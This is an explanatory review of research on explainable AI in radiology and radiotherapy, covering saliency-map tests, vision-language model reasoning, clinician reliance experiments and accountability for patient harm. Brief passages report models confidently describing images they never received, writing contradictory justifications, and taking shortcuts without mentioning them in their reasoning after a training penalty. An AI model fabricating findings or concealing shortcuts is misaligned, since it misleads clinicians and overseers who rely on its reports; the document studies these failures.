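Jaheen's November 2026 results are more favourable to saliency maps in one respect. The study tested three types of network on 1,345 mammogram views containing a cancer. In 94% to 99% of views, removing the pixels a map ranked highest lowered the cancer score more than removing those it ranked lowest. The maps therefore carried information about what the networks used.

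The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell within 5 mm of the cancer in only 58% of views of less dense breasts and 44% of views of dense ones. Radiologists most need help with dense breasts, because dense tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many cancers do, but the maps were less accurate there. Much of the gap arose because cancers in dense breasts were more often clusters of calcium specks, which the maps located less well than solid lumps. Adjusting for such differences reduced the gap from 14 to about 8 percentage points, and it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

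The networks also relied less on the cancer when the breast was dense. Some of the misplaced maps may therefore have correctly shown that the network was relying on the wrong part of the image. A developer could use that information, but a radiologist who saw only the map would not know whether the map or the network was wrong. The images were digitised films of lesions that radiologists had already found, so the percentages may not apply to modern screening.

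#### The test can distort the result

Deletion tests also have a weakness, because their results can depend on how parts of the image are removed. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) examined this on magnetic resonance images of the breast. The score was the network's average confidence as a program removed the image piece by piece, so a lower score meant a better map. When the program painted the pieces black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347, practically the same as the 0.355 for removal in random order. When it instead excluded the pieces from the network's calculations, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and random order scored 0.512.

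The likely reason is that black patches make an image unlike any the network was trained on, so its confidence falls sharply whichever patches are removed first. A developer who tested Grad-CAM only with black patches might reject a reasonably good method. Grad-CAM and one other method ranked highest however the patches were removed, but their order varied. The network was right in only 57% of cases, so the ranking may not hold for more accurate networks.

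#### Looking for the region a model really used

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, found a way to separate errors in the attribution map from errors in the model. They asked six vision-language models whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding and kept the questions each model answered correctly. They then used an image editor to erase the finding from the area that experts had marked. If this changed the answer and editing the rest of the image did not, the researchers could be fairly sure that the model had used the marked area.

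They then tested 11 explanation methods on these cases, and none reliably found the right area. They scored each method by overlap, which is the area shared by the method's box and the experts' box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. On one of three image collections, the best existing method reached 39% by marking nearly the whole image. On another, no existing method exceeded 14%.

Xiong and colleagues also built a method that blanks out one named part of the anatomy at a time and measures how the answer changes. It raised the overlap to 54% on the first collection but only to 15% on the second. Turning a blurred map into a box loses detail, which may make the older methods look somewhat worse than they are. Even so, these were the easiest cases to explain, because the models had answered correctly and used the expected part of the image.

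*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the model's developers, describes tools that link the radiology model's answers to regions of the image, and calls them exploratory rather than validated.

### Whether written reasoning reflects the image

A model's written reasoning explains its reading of an image only if the image shaped the reasoning and the reasoning shaped the answer. Researchers have tested both links, with quite different results.

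#### From reasoning to answer

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested whether the reasoning of two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, affects their answers. They changed one clinical detail in a model's own reasoning, such as "enlarged" to "normal", put the edited text back as though the model had just produced it, and let the model complete its answer. The answer changed to match the edit in 73.5% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. Rewording the text without changing its meaning changed at most 3.3% of answers, which suggests that the answers often depended on the meaning of the reasoning.

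The result depended heavily on the set-up. When the same edited text was presented as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med followed it in only 33.3% of cases. Both models were also poor at following edits that swapped left and right. LLaVA-Med's answer followed the swap in 17% of cases and MedGemma's in 47%. A clinician who reads "left" in the reasoning therefore has little assurance that the answer is based on it, and treating the wrong side is one of the errors that physics reviewers look for.

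Other tests give a less favourable picture. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, gave written medical questions to 14 language models and found that corrupting the reasoning left accuracy essentially unchanged. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that when Afolabi and colleagues removed reasoning steps one at a time, only about 10% of the steps affected the answer. That figure may understate the influence of the reasoning as a whole, because if two steps make the same point, removing only one of them leaves the answer unchanged.

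#### From evidence to reasoning

Xu and colleagues also changed clinical details in the questions. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", a model still reasoned about the acute illness and gave the same answer. In 72.9% of such edits, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change. Keeping the answer was usually defensible (two clinicians confirmed this for 98.5% of a sample), but sound reasoning would normally have included the new fact. Most of the models were small, and the team could not read the reasoning of the three commercial ones.

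A more basic problem with images is that a model may describe one it never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025 about images that they had not supplied. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When the questions were about medical images, the invented findings tended towards serious disease, including heart attacks and skin cancer.

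The team then trained a small language model that could not process images on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. Using patterns in the wording of the questions, it scored higher than every leading model the team tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were plausible and sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones, even though none could have been based on an X-ray.

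Newer research suggests that the problem can be partly fixed. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training that stopped a model from inventing findings in blank images. The trained model still invented some findings when given a real scan of the right type from the wrong case. In a hospital, a mixed-up scan is the more worrying error, because staff would probably notice a blank one. The trained model also sometimes refused to answer about valid images.

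Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, tested four small open models in a similar way. They replaced each mammogram with a blank image or an unrelated photograph, or left it out, and added "none of the above" to the possible answers. InternVL3 chose that option for 91% of these BI-RADS questions, while MedGemma always gave a BI-RADS category, with a stated confidence of about 95 out of 100.

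One of their examples shows how written reasoning can still help a reader. For a mammogram whose correct category was BI-RADS 0 (incomplete), InternVL3 gave the right category but described a normal breast, which would be category 1. A radiologist who read the reasoning could see that it contradicted the answer. MedGemma also described a normal breast but chose category 1, so its answer was wrong but consistent with its reasoning. A contradiction is a good reason to distrust an output, but consistency is weak evidence that the output is right, since the answer and the reasoning were both wrong in most of the BI-RADS cases with readable reasoning.

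*Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) similarly reports that when researchers swapped the image accompanying a question, models sometimes kept their answer and wrote a new, contradictory description to support it. By contrast, *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) reports that written reasoning made radiologists more confident and helped them look for errors. Greater confidence is welcome only if the reasoning is reliable. The same doubt about reliability applies to the SAGE planning logs, which Nusrat and colleagues suggest examining after an adverse outcome.

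Developers can also make a model's written reasoning less informative by accident. In a small Google training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

### Does oversight need explanation?

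Many people take it for granted that nobody can oversee a black box. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. To oversee an AI output is to judge whether it is right for this patient.
2. Nobody can judge that without knowing why the AI gave it.
3. Current explanation methods reveal why.

If all three premises are true, a hospital can make oversight possible by buying software that provides explanations of its outputs, but if only the first two are true, the hospital cannot oversee its software with today's tools.

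#### Overseeing as judging the case

The first premise is mostly right. An overseer usually has to form a view of the case, but can sometimes reject an output without judging it. If a department's documentation shows that its contouring software has never been tested on patients with artificial hips, a radiographer can reject the software's contours for such a patient on that basis alone, without examining them.

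#### Contours and doses

A physician can judge a contour without knowing why the network drew it there, by checking it against the scan. A bladder contour that is 5 mm out is wrong whatever the reason for it, and the physician can accept a correctly placed one even if the network relied on something odd. Even for the harder targets in the Essen experiment, it is not clear that a saliency map would have shown the physicians where the edge lay.

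A recommendation of 66 Gy instead of 60 Gy is different because the scan does not show which dose is better, so the reasons for the recommendation help. If feature weights show that tumour size drove the recommendation, the oncologist can check the recorded size and may find that someone typed 7 cm instead of 4 cm. The evaluators of ARCliDS did something similar when they objected that its predicted risk of lung complications barely rose with dose.

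Still, knowing the software's reasons is not enough to verify a dose. Suppose a perfectly faithful explanation shows that the software recommended 66 Gy because the patient's lungs are healthy. The oncologist still doesn't know whether patients with healthy lungs live longer after 66 Gy, which only evidence from treated patients can establish. So the premise is false for contours, and for doses it is true but omits the need for this evidence, which is harder to meet.

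A marked mammogram falls between the two. The box shows the reader where to look, which may be all they need. But for many of the cancers that the London arbitrators dismissed, the software had marked the wrong place, and an accurate explanation of why it marked that place might only have given the arbitrators more reason to dismiss them.

#### The false hope objection

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) dispute the third premise in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They argue that current methods cannot reassure anyone about a decision for an individual patient. Their main point applies even when a map highlights the right area. If the hottest part of a chest X-ray map covers an area of pneumonia, the map still does not show whether the network responded to the cloudy lung tissue, the outline of the heart nearby or some texture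 that no radiologist would consider. Readers have to interpret the map themselves, and they tend to choose the interpretation they hoped for.

Later tests mostly support them. Xiong and colleagues found that existing methods often fail to find the right area. Written reasoning, which seemed likely to show what a model responded to, can describe images that do not exist. But current methods do reveal something. Jaheen's maps passed a removal test in nearly every view, and Bhowal and colleagues found that editing the written reasoning changed most answers.

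One option is to build models whose workings people can follow from the start, such as prototype models, rather than reconstruct the reasons afterwards. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* sees a strong case for such a model when it performs as well as a black box. Even then, a radiologist told that a region "resembles" a stored example of cancer may not know in what respect.

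Another reply is that explanations are useful to developers, which Ghassemi and colleagues accept. A developer who looks at hundreds of maps and keeps seeing chest drains highlighted has found a likely shortcut. The maps need not all be faithful, because the developer can test the suspicion by measuring how well the network performs on patients without drains. A clinician who has only one patient's map cannot run that test.

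A heat map can expose a shortcut that relies on a visible object in one place, such as a drain, but it will not expose every shortcut. Mammography networks have also learned to recognise the look of images from a particular manufacturer's machines. That look is spread over the whole image, so no hot spot would reveal it.

#### Proven reliability instead

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, questions why medicine should demand explanations at all. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of why it works. Medicine has also abandoned many treatments that had a convincing theory behind them but failed in trials. London concludes that careful evidence of accuracy and reliability on a defined task matters more than an explanation.

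The MASAI trial is a good example of London's point. It gave health services a reason to use AI in screening without anyone needing to know why the software scored any particular mammogram as it did. By the same standard, a department that wants safer contours would do better to measure the software's errors on local patients than to buy saliency maps.

There are three good replies to London's argument. Reliability is an average, but an overseer has to deal with an individual patient, who may differ from everyone in the trial. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, while software can behave differently after an upgrade or on another scanner. And a network that relies on a shortcut can pass a validation study if the shortcut also works on the study's data. For example, if most of the X-rays showing a collapsed lung also showed a drain, a network could pass by detecting the drain.

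London could answer that each of these problems calls for better testing, for example on patients without drains, and that an unfaithful explanation would solve none of them. That seems right, but testing only covers the failures that someone thought to look for, and explanations have helped people think of them. For an individual patient, a well-tested uncertainty estimate may be more useful than a heatmap, because it warns the reader that the case is unlike those the software was trained on.

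Dose recommendations are the hardest to justify on either view. No trial has shown that patients do better when oncologists follow ARCliDS, so it does not meet London's standard, and an explanation cannot make up for the missing evidence. In the meantime, the software can give oncologists some modest help. It can list the facts it used, so that they can check them against the patient's record, and show how the recommendation would change if one of those facts were different.

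## Whether explanations help clinicians catch AI errors

An explanation might help clinicians decide when to trust the software even if it reveals little about the software, and a faithful explanation might fail to help. Experiments should therefore test whether an explanation makes clinicians follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often.

### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Recording what clinicians think before they see the advice is the clearest way to measure it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) did this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease, then saw the answer from CORA, an AI assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and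 cites what it finds. The physicians judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

The table covers the cases in which following or rejecting the advice decided whether the physician ended up right.

| | Followed the advice | Rejected the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first (171 decisions) | 110 (64%), appropriate | 61 (36%), too little reliance |
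| AI wrong, physician right at first (48 decisions) | 17 (35%), too much reliance | 31 (65%), appropriate |

Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The citations seem to have persuaded physicians whether or not CORA's answer was right. When CORA was right, physicians who thought at least one citation supported its answer adopted that answer 77% of the time, compared with 34% for those who saw no support. When CORA was wrong, physicians who saw no support kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, but those who saw support kept it in only 8 of 23.

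Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so they can't show that the citations caused these differences. A physician who already found an answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously, despite instructions to rate the two separately.

Explanations can raise average accuracy even when they make clinicians less likely to catch the software's errors. Suppose software gives correct advice in 900 of 1,000 cases. Without explanations, clinicians follow 80% of the correct advice and 40% of the wrong advice. With explanations, they follow 90% of the correct advice and 60% of the wrong advice. If everyone who rejects wrong advice finds the right answer, correct decisions rise from 780 to 850, but the number of wrong recommendations accepted also rises, from 40 to 60. A hospital might reasonably accept that trade-off, but it could not cite the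 higher accuracy as evidence that explanations had helped its staff catch errors.

### Boxes, heatmaps and typical cases

Experiments from before 2025 used simpler explanations than today's systems can produce, mostly marks on an image. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, tested whether explanations help when the advice is correct. They gave 222 physicians correct advice on chest X-rays, sometimes with an annotation showing where the finding was. Annotations raised the accuracy of emergency and internal medicine physicians by 5.7 percentage points. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which could be due to chance, although the annotation seemed to help them considerably on the hardest case.

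Another American experiment, in 2022, included wrong advice. It involved 220 physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and most were still in training. Each looked at eight chest X-rays and then saw advice from a simulated AI tool, which was right for six of them and wrong for two. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to one of two kinds of explanation, either a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly led to the advice or a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, shown next to the patient's.

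| | Box on the image | Comparison with a typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnosis when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 20 seconds | 24 seconds |

Boxes helped physicians use correct advice. When the advice was wrong, boxes made a small difference that could easily be chance, and the experiment had few such cases. The researchers also measured how quickly physicians aligned their diagnosis with the advice, and treated quick agreement as a sign of relying on it without checking. Boxes increased quick agreement whether the advice was right or wrong. The physicians did not rate either kind of explanation as significantly more useful, so asking them which they preferred would not have revealed the effect.

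The experiment shows that boxes and typical cases work differently, but it had no group that received advice alone, so it does not show whether either is better than no explanation.

#### Mammograms and attitudes to AI

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to both breasts on 15 mammograms, making 2,760 decisions. Eight of the 30 suggested categories were wrong. Some radiologists saw only the suggestion, some could also open a heatmap, and some could open both a heatmap and a chart of the features behind the suggestion, such as the shape and margin of a mass.

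Neither the heatmaps nor the chart made a significant difference to the radiologists' errors. Radiologists gave the right category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. They opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they could, often before looking at the suggested category, but they looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.

The study also tested whether attitudes to AI matter. Before reading the mammograms, radiologists watched a video about AI's strengths, its weaknesses or both, or watched no video. The videos made no significant difference either. But the pilot divided 92 people among seven groups, about 13 in each, so it could have missed a moderate effect of the videos or the heatmaps.

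Being more sceptical of every suggestion might not have helped, because the radiologists were wrong 70% of the time when they disagreed with one. To do better, they needed to tell which suggestions were wrong, and the heatmaps gave them little help with this.

#### Software with a built-in bias

Explanations should be most valuable when software repeats the same kind of mistake, because they might reveal the pattern. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a test of this idea led by Sarah Jabbour and published in JAMA in 2023. The 457 participants, who were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' respiratory failure. Half of them saw explanations marked on the chest X-ray.

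| Help from AI | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and even that could be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a modest benefit is possible, but the explanations did not cancel out the harm. According to Jabbour, a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it shows about the model. A doctor who sees a highlighted patch of X-ray may take it as evidence of disease when it is evidence of a fault in the software.

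### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of diagnoses

Language models can give reasons in words, which clinicians might find easier to question than a coloured patch. The best test so far in radiology is *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The other three groups saw GPT-4's output as either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

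Radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, by 12.2 percentage points over no AI, 7.2 points over the diagnosis alone and 9.7 points over the list. The next table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. Where GPT-4 gave a list, the first item counts as its diagnosis.

| What the radiologist saw | Diagnosis right, explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong |
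|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | No such cases | 30.4% |

When the first diagnosis on GPT-4's list was wrong, radiologists still followed it most of the time, perhaps because five named options look like a complete set. One patient had cancer that had spread from a melanoma of the eye. GPT-4 listed metastatic carcinoma first, then lymphoma, two other conditions of the eye socket and sarcoidosis. The list left out melanoma, which the step-by-step version included.

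Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps radiologists recognise and correct the model's errors. The figures suggest this when reasoning is compared with the lists, but radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. They also followed correct diagnoses 94% of the time when the reasoning was wrong. If they had been checking each step, faulty reasoning would probably have led some of them to reject the diagnosis, though a radiologist who could confirm it from the scan had no need to do so.

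Some of the advantage also came from GPT-4 being more accurate when it reasoned step by step. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases with reasoning, in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis, and in 13 when it gave a list and only the first item counted. When the researchers adjusted for this statistically, the radiologists who saw reasoning still did better. When they kept only the cases in which all three versions were equally right or wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. The radiologists' accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone. This second check is strict because it removes the cases in which AI made the most difference.

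Step-by-step reasoning is therefore a promising format, but the experiment doesn't show that radiologists are better at rejecting wrong advice with it than with no explanation. GPT-4 is also an old model. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to spot.

### What the pooled evidence shows

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies that each had at least 30 clinicians. Thirteen measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations led clinicians to accept wrong advice more often. More encouragingly, clinicians in two studies trusted the AI less when it explained wrong advice.

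In a review limited to medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) report results that look more favourable overall. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it and improved decisions in 23 of 34. But only six of the 51 studies in the review explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from the AI's mistakes. Two of the six found that they do, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of deliberately wrong classifications.

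Both successful studies used methods designed to prevent over-reliance. One made the advice harder to accept without thought, and the other presented contrasting explanations. Ordinary heatmaps are not designed to do this. The reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias, mainly because so few clinicians took part.

Many apparent benefits of explanations come from comparing clinicians who have AI with explanations to clinicians who have no AI. One study in the imaging review measured the effect of the explanation separately from that of the AI's prediction. Thirty-five neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. Explanations helped dermatologists somewhat more in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma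 diagnosis accuracy*, raising the average of sensitivity and specificity from 79.9% with AI alone to 82.7%, but 20 of the 76 dermatologists did worse with the explanations.

The largest pooled analysis covers generative AI in every field, not only medicine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine results from 420 papers. AI improved people's performance more in experiments where it explained its output. They call this finding exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. The finding also concerns overall performance, which can improve even if people catch no more errors. In the experiments that tested AI alone, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

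*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants correctly overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, practically the same. Explanations did raise appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice, but this gain came from participants following correct advice more often.

### Why the results differ

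Expertise explains part of the variation. Someone who knows little about chest X-rays learns something from a box around a collapsed lung, while a radiologist has usually already seen the collapse. Non-experts are also less able to tell when an explanation is wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin disease in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues cite two studies in which experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. But experience doesn't reliably protect against wrong advice, as the very experienced radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues showed.

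Whether the clinician can check the explanation against the image probably matters more. In the experiment with boxes and typical cases, one X-ray showed a broken rib. When the advice was right, 64% of physicians who saw a box gave the correct diagnosis, compared with 46% of those who saw a typical case of a broken rib from another patient. The box showed them which rib to examine. By the same logic, a box around healthy lung should help an attentive radiologist reject a false finding.

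Boxes drawn around suspected disease can't help clinicians catch disease that the software has left unmarked. A heatmap of a mammogram may even draw the reader's eye away from the cancer. Explanations that mark a location are therefore likely to help more with false alarms than with missed disease.

The mammography pilot and the experiment with boxes also differed from clinical practice in ways that could affect their results. Radiologists made the explanations by hand to imitate good software. Maps from real software are often less accurate, which could make them less helpful, or could alert clinicians to a fault that a neatly drawn map would hide. About a quarter of the advice in these two experiments was wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

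Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings. Ud Din and colleagues describe a deployment in an emergency department, where 45 physicians received AI predictions with heatmaps while treating patients. The software was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses, so the heatmaps could not have improved them.

### What is known for radiotherapy

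There is hardly any direct evidence from radiotherapy on whether explanations help clinicians catch AI errors. All the evaluators of ARCliDS saw the same graphs with its dose recommendations, so the effect of the graphs can't be separated from that of the recommendations. A related lung cancer study, *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, has the same limitation. In it, 20 physicians predicted how patients' disease would develop, then predicted again after seeing an AI prediction and its feature weights together. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, but the study can't show how much the weights contributed.

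The closest experiment on contours tested a display of uncertainty rather than an explanation. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) asked four Swedish oncologists to correct AI contours of the prostate and rectum in 35 patients. At least four weeks later, the oncologists corrected the same AI contours again, with a coloured map showing where ten versions of the network disagreed.

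Three oncologists worked 14% to 33% faster with the uncertainty map, saving one or two minutes per patient. They always used the map second, so practice may account for some of the time saved. In the areas of lowest uncertainty, they made half as many edits as they had without the map. The missing edits may have been unnecessary, but the researchers had no independent reference contour, so they could not tell whether those edits would have been improvements. The oncologists also commented that less experienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured areas, which would be a problem if all ten versions were wrong in the same way.

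Clinicians seem to like such displays. *Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory for Clinically Deployed Thoracic Radiotherapy Auto-Contouring* (2026) reports that users of a chest contouring tool, now in routine use at a hospital in Bangladesh, switched on its uncertainty display in 88% of AI-assisted cases. How much such a display helps depends on whether the areas it marks as uncertain are the ones that contain errors. Many studies of uncertainty in medical contouring never test this, according to *Budget-Aware Uncertainty for Radiotherapy Segmentation QA Using nnU-Net* (2026).

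A hospital could run the missing experiment fairly easily by planting errors in the AI's output and randomly assigning reviewers to see an explanation, an uncertainty map or neither. A similar test of dose recommendations would be much harder because the right answers are not known.

### Other ways to help clinicians catch errors

#### Stating how confident the software is

A confidence figure takes less time to read than an explanation, but it can mislead in a similar way. Jackson and colleagues found one study in which showing clinicians the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall but lowered performance when the AI was highly certain, possibly because clinicians stopped checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which draws on research mostly outside medicine, concludes that neither confidence figures nor feature-based explanations reliably improve people's judgement of when to rely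 on AI, and both can increase over-reliance.

According to the same source, contrastive explanations, which give reasons for and against an answer, reduce over-reliance but also lead people to reject more correct advice. That trade-off might be worthwhile for a rare and dangerous error. In breast screening, where nearly every woman is healthy, it could be harmful if it led readers to reject correct "normal" results.

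#### Deciding before seeing the advice

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's output is one of the better-supported ways to reduce over-reliance. Both *Human-AI Complementarity* and *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* report that it can have this effect, whereas richer explanations can increase over-reliance.

Delaying the AI's advice does not always help. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Making them start the task before they could see the AI's advice did not significantly improve their overall performance. When people could choose whether to see the advice, those who asked for it followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong, apparently because they were already unsure. Delaying advice to protect clinicians from AI errors may also make correct advice less useful. Spitzer and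 colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them early but did little once doctors had formed a view.

#### Warnings and training on known failures

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning made people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias. The videos about AI's weaknesses in the mammography pilot had no such effect. In the studies of AI knowledge that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, that knowledge either made no difference to clinicians' decisions or made them worse.

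The Royal College of Radiologists wants reviewers to have a list of a product's known errors, and general knowledge about AI is a poor substitute for it. Trials have yet to compare such a list with an on-screen explanation, but the list can direct reviewers to places where the software tends to leave something out, which a heatmap cannot easily do.

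## Who is accountable when an AI-supported decision harms a patient

Reviewers miss some AI errors even when they have explanations, so some of these errors will harm patients. People will then ask who was responsible, but "responsible" has at least four meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished similar meanings in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968).

| Sense of "responsible" | Question | What settles it |
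|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | Would the patient have escaped injury if this person had acted differently? | Medical and technical evidence |
| Having a professional duty | Was it this person's job to prevent the harm? | Regulations, professional guidance and local protocols |
| Deserving moral blame | Did this person act wrongly without a good excuse? | What they knew and could reasonably have done |
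| Owing compensation | Does this person have to pay? | Law, contracts and insurance |

Someone can be responsible in one sense and not in another. An insurer can be responsible for paying compensation without having done anything wrong. A physicist who forgets a check has failed in a duty, but causes no harm if a colleague catches the error. Accountability is the duty to answer for a decision and bear its consequences, and liability is the part of it that courts enforce. Accountability usually falls first on whoever had the professional duty.

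### A higher dose and a damaged lung

In a hypothetical case, a woman with lung cancer also has interstitial lung disease, a scarring of the lungs that makes radiation more dangerous. Her oncologist would normally prescribe 60 Gy, but an AI tool recommends 66 Gy and the oncologist accepts. A physicist verifies that the machine delivers 66 Gy as prescribed. Four months later, the woman develops severe pneumonitis and needs oxygen at home.

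An inquiry finds that the manufacturer had trained the tool on almost no patients with scarred lungs and had left this out of the instructions. The hospital had tested the tool on 20 past patients, none of whom had scarring, and had not told its oncologists which patients to exclude.

Even so, nobody can be sure that the extra dose caused the injury, because some patients like her develop pneumonitis at 60 Gy. Suppose the risk is 20% at 60 Gy and 30% at 66 Gy. If 100 such patients receive 66 Gy, 30 develop pneumonitis, and 20 of those would have developed it at the lower dose too. The probability that the extra dose caused her injury is therefore:

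(30% − 20%) / 30% = 33%

If it did, the oncologist directly caused the injury by prescribing the dose. The oncologist also had a duty to choose a dose that suited this patient, and the scarring was in her record. How much blame they deserve depends on how they took the scarring into account. An oncologist who accepted the recommendation in ten seconds deserves more blame than one who searched the instructions for a warning about scarring, found none and asked a colleague. The oncologist would probably owe compensation if competent colleagues would have kept to 60 Gy.

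The physicist contributed to the injury only by letting a correctly delivered treatment go ahead. Their duty at that point was to make sure the machine delivered the prescription, and they did. They are therefore not to blame, and there is no good reason to make them pay. That would change if they had also led the testing of the tool before the hospital started using it.

The hospital chose the tool, tested it on too narrow a group and set no limits on its use. It had a duty to do better, and the managers who approved the tool may deserve some of the blame. The hospital could owe compensation both for its own failings and as the oncologist's employer.

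Only the manufacturer could have known what was missing from the training data. If its staff recognised the gap and kept quiet to protect sales, they deserve more blame than anyone else in the case. If none of them thought about scarred lungs, they were careless. Whether the company has to pay depends a good deal on where the patient lives.

#### When the oncologist overrides good advice

Suppose instead that the tool recommends 60 Gy because of the scarring, but the oncologist prescribes 66 Gy and the same injury follows. The physicist's position is unchanged. The manufacturer's tool gave sound advice, and the hospital's poor testing did not contribute to the injury, although the hospital may still have to pay as the oncologist's employer. The oncologist now bears nearly all the remaining responsibility.

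The oncologist might still have an excuse. If the tool had recommended implausibly low doses for the last ten patients, it was reasonable to distrust it, even though that led to the wrong dose this time. But the record of the recommendation would help the patient's lawyer, because it shows that the tool had displayed the safer dose.

An oncologist who overrides the tool can also harm a patient by undertreating her. If the tool's recommendation of 66 Gy was sound, but the oncologist gave 60 Gy and the tumour grew back, the patient would have to show that the extra 6 Gy would have controlled it. This is usually very hard to prove for an individual patient.

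### What professional bodies expect

*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Physics* (2023), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency and endorsed by the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, gives the fullest list of duties for medical physicists. It states that if someone uses an AI product inappropriately, physicists are "in principle accountable" for the physical and technical side of local validation, acceptance, maintenance, safety and quality assurance.

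Most of these duties arise long before anyone treats a patient. Before purchase, the physicist studies how the vendor trained and validated the system and tests it on local data. Before first clinical use, the physicist leads a formal risk assessment and works with the rest of the team on a protocol that defines each person's role. After every software update, the physicist leads new acceptance tests. Staff report all safety problems to the physicist, who raises them with the vendor.

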